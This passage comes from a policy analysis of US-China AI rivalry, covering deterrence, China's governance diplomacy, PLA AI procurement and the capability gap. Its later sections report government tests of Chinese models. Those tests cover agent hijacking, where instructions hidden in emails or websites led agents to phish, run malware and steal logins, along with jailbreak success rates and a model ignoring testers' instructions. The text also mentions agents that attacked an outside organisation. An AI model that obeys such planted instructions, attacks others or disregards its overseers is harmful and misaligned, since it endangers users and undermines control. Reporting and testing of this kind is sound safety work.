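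Uncertainty also creates pressure to strike early. Suppose Beijing expects to lose its ability to stop an American project within the next 6 to 18 months. It may miss its chance if it waits for better evidence, but acting now may start a war over a project that would have failed anyway. A government that fears for its survival may well choose to act, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. American leaders who expected an attack would then have reason to hide the project or strike first.

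In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers produced with Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among writers who think AI could reduce conflicts that start through misperception and miscalculation. But governments would need this help before the most dangerous stage of the race, and they would have to trust advice from a system they might not fully understand.

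The history of sabotage is only mildly encouraging. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks show that governments will sometimes use force to stop a technology they fear. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States or China could. A state can also rebuild what it loses, which is one reason to expect sabotage to delay AI development rather than end it. *Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion about deterrence. Even a delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer.

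Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right precautions could make those threats a stable deterrent. Supporters also see deterrence as a possible basis for agreements and inspections. The point about sabotage is a reasonable answer to the charge that the plan would create a new danger, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter anyone. Beijing might decide against attacking an American data centre for fear of nuclear war, and an American government that expected this would carry on with its AI programme.

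### What each government would need to see

The two approaches overlap. The MIRI draft ultimately relies on the threat of the same cyberattacks and air strikes as MAIM, and its notes describe this threat as core to the agreement. Supporters of MAIM hope that fear of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections.

The two proposals differ most over when to stop. The treaty would ban training at a level that leading models had already passed in 2025, which leaves a wide margin for error but gives up many of the benefits of better AI. Deterrence would let both countries continue until one came close to superintelligence. That would leave little time to act, and sabotaging a data centre would achieve little once a system had copied itself to computers elsewhere. But deterrence does not require a government's agreement, so it might restrain one that would never let foreign inspectors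 into its laboratories.

Both approaches require each government to see what the other's programme is doing. Under the treaty, inspectors would have to account for every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, including those on military bases. Deterrence needs less detail, because a government has to identify only the few projects that might soon produce a superintelligence. But deterrence would have to rely much more on spying, and a false alarm could lead to an attack on a country with nuclear weapons, rather than to an unnecessary inspection as under the treaty.

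## How the matter looks from Beijing

For a Chinese official, the rival programme that could cause a catastrophe is the American one, although Chinese leaders rarely say so bluntly. Publicly, they say that AI must stay under human control, that countries should govern it through the United Nations, and that American export controls and exclusive blocs make everyone less safe.

### What the government means by control

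Xi Jinping set out China's position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The initiative calls on governments to keep AI under human control and to test systems according to the risk they pose. It also states that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back.

In November 2025, the Chinese government extended the demand for human control to weapons systems in a white paper on arms control, according to Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026). Yuan teaches at the University of Sydney and wrote his paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul-based group that works to reduce nuclear risks. He adds that China has proposed agreements against using AI-enabled weapons to attack another country's strategic assets. But he calls its position ambivalent, because Beijing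 has declined to endorse the declarations of the main international forum on responsible military AI. The United States also did not endorse the forum's declaration in February 2026.

At the White House in September, Xi told Trump that the two strongest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November he called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. At the same summit, Trump opposed any global regulation that might stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, although Bessent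 later spoke of an understanding about military decisions.

Xi's words are easy to misread in English because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the Communist Party counts its own hold on power as part of security. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and ideological stability as well as critical infrastructure, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*. A chatbot that criticises the Party is unsafe in this sense, even if it could never escape its operators' control. An official call for controllable AI is therefore weak evidence that China is working on loss of control as alignment researchers understand it.

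### The United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai

China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance because every country has a seat there. Beijing sees the alternative as a group of American allies writing the rules and then applying them to China. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

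China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Membership has since grown to 38, and China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that none of the original signatories belonged to the G7 or the European Union.

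Much of what China offers through this diplomacy is practical help. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, Lin lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 of them. WAICO's members are also supposed to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. That could spread Chinese standards widely, but neither Lin nor the state news agency mentions any power for WAICO to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. WAICO also cannot restrain the American programme while the United States stays outside it. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Trump is instead promoting Pax Silica, an initiative to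 protect AI and chip supply chains from China.

### Export controls and the call to slow down

Chinese officials see American export controls as an attempt to keep China permanently behind. Xi warned in July against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry told the United States in April to stop "technological coercion", after Washington accused China of taking intellectual property from American AI laboratories.

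The dispute resumed in September over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. The Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies used the method, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

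Amodei published his call for a slowdown a few days later. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* and others reported this as a rejection of slower development. In the quoted remarks, Guo criticises the spirit of the proposal and does not mention the pace of research, but Vesti.bg also describes Beijing as unwilling to accept outside limits on development, however strictly it regulates AI at home.

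An official in Beijing can believe AI is dangerous and still reject Amodei's plan. If American and Chinese laboratories slowed down by the same amount, the American lead would remain, and the plan's tighter chip controls would lengthen it. A *Global Times* editorial fairly described the essay as "packed with containment provisions". The Foreign Ministry's response is therefore weak evidence of how China would answer a proposal that restrained both countries equally.

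Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute sums up Beijing's difficulty by asking, if the United States wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while denying it frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" One possible answer is a hotline like the one Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, while the West was restricting exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union. The United States and China could warn each other about an escaped AI agent without any sale of chips. Joint testing of frontier models would be harder to arrange, because each government would suspect the other of using the tests to learn how its best systems work.

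### Why the American programme looks dangerous

American companies have the strongest models, so one of them will probably build the first system able to escape its operators. Their agents already broke into outside organisations in 2026, and no Chinese regulator could have stopped them from targeting one in China.

The US military is also adopting AI quickly. In a strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth accepted the risks of imperfect alignment and told the armed forces to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of the memo's leading projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

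That last demand led to an open dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court, while OpenAI agreed to supply the department.

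The United States and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The Wall Street Journal reported that, despite Trump's order, US Central Command had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Yuan cites the strikes, which killed much of Iran's top leadership within hours, as evidence of how far armies have integrated AI. At WAICO's first meeting, an Iranian official blamed American and Israeli use of AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Minab. The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports the accusation but gives no evidence that AI selected the target.

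A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the American government will not let a supplier's safety limits constrain it. The US military does have limits of its own. Qi points to a Pentagon directive that requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the Pentagon wrote that directive and can change it, so it offers Beijing little reassurance.

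Chinese analysts worry most that AI could enable an American disarming strike on China's nuclear forces. Yuan explains that AI could also improve the early warning American missile defences need to shoot down missiles China launched in return. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 Chinese missiles would survive an attack today. If better tracking cut that number to 5, and American interceptors could stop 5, China could no longer count on retaliating. This would not require superintelligence, and perfectly aligned American software would make the threat to China worse.

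### Disagreement among Chinese experts

Some Chinese scientists also fear that AI could escape human control altogether. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and his colleagues Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan joined Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). It warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. Because Chinese scientists helped write it, Beijing can't dismiss every warning of this kind as an American attempt at containment.

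Specialists in international security usually worry more about escalation. Qi argues that keeping a human in control of nuclear launches is not enough, because armies are building AI into many parts of the systems that inform the person making that decision. He suggests a deliberately narrow communication channel, which the two governments would use during an incident to establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, faked, local or spreading. They would exchange a few facts, such as the sector affected and how confident they were about the source, and leave blame until later. This could help with a false alarm or an escaped AI agent, provided each side believed what the other told it.

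Yuan finds that Chinese analysts have relatively little trust in AI for nuclear command. They cite unexplained errors, tampered data and shortened decision times. They are still generally confident that nuclear stability can survive, partly because nuclear powers can hide and harden their weapons and keep spares. They expect AI to change conventional war more than nuclear war.

Military writers tend to put more weight on the opportunity. They say AI could let the PLA "overtake on the curve", as a driver might pass a faster car on a bend. They expect intelligent command systems to predict an enemy's moves and speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A country behind in older military technology may welcome a new one that makes its rival's experience less valuable. Yuan judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is rapidly closing the gap. The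 same analysts often describe both the advantages and the dangers, so a Chinese article about escalation doesn't show that its author wants the PLA to slow down.

They also differ over how far diplomacy can help. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the *Global Times* after the Shenzhen meeting that officials should now put the two presidents' understandings into practice. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the three the presidents held that year, but said it would not change America's choice to compete with China, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

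### When each side fears the other's programme

Chinese officials can use the American argument for staying ahead to argue that China must catch up, because American companies have lost control of their agents and Washington seems to want permanent dominance. Each country then sees its own haste as self-defence. Qi warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security", because each treats the other's new deployments as a reason to deploy more itself.

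In an ordinary security dilemma, two states that only want to protect themselves frighten each other by arming. He thinks this case is worse because China and the United States each also hope that AI will shift the balance of power in their favour. If he is right, better communication would reduce the fear but not end the competition.

Mutual suspicion also makes offers of restraint less convincing. The *Global Times* treats an American slowdown plan as containment, and Americans can treat China's appeals for global rules as the weaker side's attempt to gain time. Both suspicions have some basis. An offer would be more believable if the country making it gave up something valuable, or if the other side could check that it was being kept.

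Beijing's position differs from Washington's, though, because the United States is ahead. In the earlier illustrative case, the American programme is 80% likely to arrive first but only half as dangerous as the Chinese one, and the total risk is 24%. If China halved the risk from its own programme, the total would fall to 20%, but if the United States did the same, it would fall to 16%, which is twice the reduction. Beijing therefore has a stronger interest than Washington in rules that bind both countries, apart from the advantage a follower gains when the leader slows down.

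China's nuclear arsenal is also much smaller than America's, although it is growing, so better American tracking threatens China more than better Chinese tracking threatens America. Yuan cites research suggesting that China is itself placing sensors in the oceans and in space to track American submarines around the world. If that succeeds, American planners will have the same fear.

The largest difference may be in how much each government can find out about the other's programme. Anyone in Beijing can read OpenAI's account of how its agents attacked Hugging Face, or follow Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon through the American courts. This openness gives Beijing solid evidence for its fears. A Chinese company is very unlikely to sue the PLA, and American officials have no comparable record of the Chinese programme. They must infer much of what it is doing from procurement notices, patents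 and military journals.

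## What China's military and state are building

Most of what outsiders know about China's military AI comes from the PLA's purchasing notices. The PLA advertises some of the products it wants and later announces which organisations won the contracts. The notices that researchers have studied mostly concern military AI, such as software that tracks ships or helps commanders make decisions. They are poor evidence about whether China is building superintelligence, because a government doing so secretly would not invite public bids.

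### What the PLA has asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The three researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out requests related to AI, then used the model to translate them. They also read a large subset themselves and checked it against the Chinese text.

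The total uses a broad definition of "AI-related" that includes data management, virtual reality and hardware that might run AI, so it is not a count of weapons. Many requests are for things any army might buy, such as weather forecasts for ships, translation software and cameras for base gates.

Several requests are for decision support. One is for software to predict "the future direction" of certain kinds of events, another is for a system that combines large general-purpose models for video, speech, text and code, and a third is for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has a particular reason to want such tools, because it does not trust its own officers' judgement. This distrust is hard to reconcile with the many articles in the PLA's newspaper about the commander's final authority. If the PLA buys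 software to make up for weak officers, it may not encourage them to overrule the software.

Software that predicts political events could also make a crisis harder to manage. If the United States sent an aircraft carrier to reassure Taiwan and said publicly that it planned no attack, a program trained on past conflicts might give great weight to the ship's movement and none to the statement. Probasco and colleagues advise Washington to rethink how it sends signals to Beijing and to talk to Chinese officials about the responsible use of decision-support software.

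Many other requests are for ways to find American forces. The PLA wanted AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, track ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, and work out the orbits and probable abilities of satellites. Some of the space requests are too short to show whether "target detection" means more than noticing an object. The submarine requests matter most for nuclear stability, because some American submarines carry missiles that are meant to survive a first strike. But asking for better sonar software is far from being able to locate every missile submarine at sea.

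For cyber operations, the PLA asked for tools that detect intruders, lure them into decoy systems and trace them. One request to test encryption methods apparently refers to a standard that the Japanese government used until 2013, which suggests an interest in reading old intercepted messages. The PLA also wanted a deepfake system with a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages, from which operators could make false recordings. In other requests, it sought software to detect deepfakes.

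A request shows only that some office in the PLA wanted a product, not whether a company delivered it, whether it worked or whether any unit uses it. The study covers no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons systems. It leaves most requests for robots, driverless vehicles and chips to later papers. It also doesn't count requests by military task, so it can't show what share concerned targeting.

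Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting widely and expects some projects to fail. The pattern may also reflect which requests the PLA chooses to publish. Public notices help it reach companies beyond its usual suppliers, but it can give a large or sensitive project to a state arms maker without advertising it. Other researchers will find the results hard to check, because the notices are no longer online and the study withholds references to individual documents.

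### Who supplies it

Contract awards are somewhat stronger evidence than requests, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier and agreed to pay. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so these contracts are a very small part of the total.

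The study looks more closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Total value, where published | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

China's established arms makers still get the most valuable work. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts, more than any other company. But 243 of the 338 suppliers report no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to a large speech-recognition company, won 20 of these, the most in that group. McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own disclosures, and they expect many of these firms to have unreported ties to the state.

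This variety of suppliers makes American sanctions less effective. Washington can blacklist the well-known arms makers, but most of the newer companies and universities in the study were not under US sanctions. Some requests in the later CSET study were also for DeepSeek's models, which any supplier can install without DeepSeek's involvement.

The PLA published 1,039 AI contract awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. It was probably buying more AI, although it may also have published a larger share of its contracts.

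### General-purpose models in the armed forces

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the PLA wants to use China's best-known general-purpose models as well as specialised software. Some of it comes from a congressional report of 20 November by John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees. Their inquiry was mainly about American companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products (House Select Committee on the CCP, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

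A report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee cites a July 2026 notice in which the PLA sought DeepSeek for a cyber training range, a simulated network where people practise attack and defence. The committees also found Chinese models intended for military networks with no internet connection. On such a network, the developer of an open-weight model cannot update its safeguards or see what soldiers ask it to do.

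The committees also describe visits to Zhipu by people linked to the PLA Cyberspace Force. They have "moderate confidence" that a channel exists between the company and the force. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a firmer one. Such visitors might come to direct the company's research or to see a product demonstration.

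These findings don't show that the PLA directs Zhipu, that Zhipu trained a model for it, or that the PLA used DeepSeek in a real attack. The committees' classified annex may contain more. Both chairmen want the United States to build its own open-weight alternative, so they have a political reason to stress the danger. The procurement notice is stronger evidence, but it is not very surprising, since the Pentagon is also putting commercial models on its classified networks.

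According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), Xi told a meeting of the Party's Political Bureau on 30 July that the armed forces should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually establish an "intelligent military system". The wording suggests drones and the networks that connect them, and Xinhua's account does not mention frontier models. Xi also asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions and a continued fight against corruption. The speech shows his priorities but not how much progress officials have made on them. If corruption remains a serious problem, some of the money for military AI may never produce a working system.

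### Whether the state is trying to build superintelligence

The best public evidence suggests that Beijing had no programme to build superintelligence in 2026, although several Chinese companies were trying to build it on their own.

Kyle Chan, the Brookings scholar who described the hospital accident, told the House Select Committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI. Chan (2026) wrote in his testimony that they want AI as a general-purpose technology that will "turbocharge" many industries and services. The government's "AI Plus" programme, for example, is meant to spread AI through the economy. A witness quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026) similarly said the United States was "chasing technological superiority", while China hoped to win by putting its technology to use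 and spreading it around the world.

Chinese leaders have very large ambitions for AI. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, Xi spoke in 2018 of a "lead goose effect", in which other countries would follow wherever China led. China's internet regulator has said that emerging technologies could do for China's place in the world what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain's. But steam engines changed the world because people used them in thousands of factories, so this comparison fits Chan's account at least as well as it fits a race to superintelligence.

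State funding is harder to reconcile with his account. In July 2025, state-backed investors in Shanghai put 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) into Zhipu (Caixin Global, 2025). That investment was equal to more than a quarter of the total value of all the priced PLA contracts in the CSET study. The House chairmen write that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute.

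An investor doesn't necessarily choose a company's research goals, though. A city government may only want local jobs, a successful company and a profit when it sells its shares. Zhipu has since listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which the Beijing municipal government celebrated in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026). A listed company must publish accounts and answer to outside shareholders, which makes a crash programme hard to hide there. It could still do secret work for the armed forces, as listed American arms makers do.

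The companies talk openly about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, named it as his company's goal in 2024. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng says that which of compute, data or algorithms holds AI back most has changed over time.

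Some of this talk is marketing. When Zhipu announced the Shanghai investment, it also presented two achievements "towards AGI". According to taibo.cn's *The "National Team" Zhipu has received a total strategic investment* (2025), one was a model for images and text with about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which is small by the standards of frontier models. But Wu and Liang probably mean what they say, as the heads of American laboratories do.

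China could get a superintelligence without a state programme if one of its companies built it first. The government could take over a company's work once it looked decisive. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations told Congress that Chinese law can compel firms to cooperate with state intelligence. The lack of a state programme today is therefore weak evidence about who would control the most powerful Chinese system in a few years.

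### What a secret project would look like

A serious secret project would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and many of the country's best researchers. A new data centre of that size would be visible from space, but the project could use part of an existing Alibaba centre. Its researchers might leave well-known companies for unknown employers, or stop publishing.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. China's leading AI companies still publish their models' weights. If several of them stopped at once, that might likewise point to a secret project, but the reason might also be commercial, because companies that give away a model lose the chance to charge for it. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has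 considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would be consistent with a secret project, but equally with fear of theft or a wish for higher prices.

The absence of such signs should make a secret project seem less likely, but not by very much. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that one exists, and thinks that it would have an even chance of leaving no public trace. After a search that finds nothing, the belief should fall to:

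(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = about 11%

The figures are invented. Someone who thinks China could hide a project almost perfectly should hardly change their mind, while someone who expects leaks should be largely reassured.

### How far behind China is

If China did try to build superintelligence, its chances of success would depend on how far it lagged behind the United States and how much compute it could gather. President Trump put the lag at a year, and David Sacks put it at three to six months. Published measurements are closer to Sacks's estimate.

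Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, records one unnamed American executive's early estimate that China was three months behind the United States in AI. Later estimates, which compare models directly, came from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, in May 2026 and from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in July. The House chairmen add a single comparison from September, when an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

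| Who gave the estimate | Date | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed American executive | April 2025 | 3 months | One person's opinion |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | About 4 months | Open-weight models |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks |
| American AI company | September 2026 | About 5 months | One model's ability to build exploits |

Epoch AI's figure measures the lag of open-weight models, which only roughly matches China's lag. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but Chinese companies may have better models that they haven't released. American companies certainly do, since OpenAI's agents were running mostly on an internal model when they attacked Hugging Face. The gap between the best systems inside each country's laboratories could therefore be larger or smaller than any of these figures.

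A similar score also doesn't mean two models are equally good at everything. HRIC (2026), a group that campaigns for human rights in China, relays reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on some benchmarks. That could happen even if Kimi K3 were months behind on most tasks, or if its developer had trained it on American models' outputs. The House chairmen conclude it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity. Their example supports that conclusion for one skill, but the UK institute's range still includes six months.

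China is much further behind in compute. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues listed about 500 machines and found that, as of early 2025, the United States had around 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. China's true share could be noticeably different, because the list covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total and Chinese owners have had good reasons not to disclose their chips since the export controls began.

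Even China's 15% share might be enough for one very large project. If five American companies split their country's 75% equally, each would have 15% of the total, and the Chinese government could match any one of them by putting every chip into a single project. It would have to shut down most of the country's other AI services, which would be hard to hide and would conflict with its plan to spread AI through the economy.

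China's chip supply may be growing quickly. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. By comparison, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek used at least 60,000 Nvidia chips of various types. But the 900,000 figure counts approvals rather than deliveries, and Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s.

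Some American chips reach institutions close to the PLA. Reuters found that a Chinese university with deep military ties bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist, and the PLA's requests include chips designed by Nvidia and AMD. China is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. HRIC notes reports that DeepSeek has begun designing a chip to run its models.

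### Why a lag in models is not a lag in military use

An army can gain a great deal from a model that is months or years behind the best. For example, TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that studies cyberattacks, found that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to do routine work and write malicious software (The Straits Times, *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*). One group used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws. Another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

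These hackers used DeepSeek, which was cheaper than China's most powerful model, Kimi K3, and refused fewer requests. TeamT5 had seen no attacks with Kimi K3, and its researchers believe that hackers find it too expensive to run. AI may not account for the whole increase in attacks, because the groups could also have hired more people or received new orders. But TeamT5 has scripts and logs that show state-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek in their operations, which is stronger evidence of use than the procurement notices provide for the PLA.

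Specialised military software depends even less on frontier models. A program that spots ships in satellite pictures needs good pictures, accurate labels and a fast connection to the people who will act on its results, but not a frontier model's skill at writing or mathematics. An army that has collected better data and practised with an ordinary program may be more dangerous than one that has just received an excellent model.

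Some American witnesses think China is already better at this practical side. *US warns of China AI, robot threat* quotes Max Finkel of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data, telling a House hearing that the United States was winning in models and chips but losing in "data and implementation". Doshi said at the same hearing that Chinese factories installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and American factories 30,000. Finkel's company would profit if the government bought more data. Factory robots are only indirect evidence about armies, but they suggest that China could manufacture military drones in very large numbers.

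Probasco and colleagues conclude only that a lead in frontier models does not guarantee the US military a lead in using AI. Their evidence doesn't show that the PLA has moved ahead. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and purges have removed most of its top command. The US armed forces have already used Claude in the campaign against Iran.

Some dangers also depend less on who is ahead than on what the weaker side can already do. For this reason, CNAS (2026) recommends judging Chinese systems in absolute terms. A model that can break into a bank is a threat to that bank even if an American model could do it faster. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

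The risk of losing control of an AI system depends much more directly on frontier capability, so China's lag probably delays that danger there without removing it. The delay will be shorter if China obtains more chips or copies American methods.

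## How safely China's programme is run

Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, so anyone with enough chips can test them, and outsiders have done so. Outsiders can't test the PLA's software, so the evidence about the armed forces comes mainly from what Chinese officers and engineers write.

Even the measured results cover only part of how safely the programme is run. Testing a published model can show how easily a criminal could misuse it, but shows much less about whether the laboratory would notice and stop a system that began to act against its developers before release.

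### American tests of Chinese models

The best-known figure about the safety of Chinese AI is that agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss.

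The figure measures agent hijacking, an attack that CAISI defines as hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a website. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails might contain an instruction to send her passwords to a stranger. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The 12-fold difference is an average for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

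A ratio means little without the rates behind it, since 12 times 0.5% is 6% and 12 times 5% is 60%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that, on one task, the older R1 model tried to steal login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

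These differences are large, but they concern attacks by outsiders. An agent that ignores every malicious email might still deceive its own developer, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being hijacked. The 12-fold figure is therefore poor evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of an AI system.

It may also be out of date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each situation, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that keeps generating new attacks against a particular model. In that experiment, which covered only one malicious task, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models whose weights are secret.

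GLM-5.2 was less reliable at refusing harmful requests. It turned down most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it that had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the biology answers were correct, so this result measures willingness to help, not ability.

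For these tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' extra filters switched on. It ran the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who had downloaded them would. The comparison is useful to a bank choosing a model but a poor measure of how careful the developers are, because some of the difference comes from the Chinese developers' decision to publish their weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

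The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found similar weaknesses. The safeguards on Moonshot AI's model did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

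In August 2026 Zhipu announced a two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). The delay did not produce strong safeguards. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the security firm Irregular gave it. Anthropic bypassed the model's safeguards with relatively simple techniques. In separate tests by Irregular, the model repeatedly copied code from memory after the testers had told it not to.

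### How far to trust the tester

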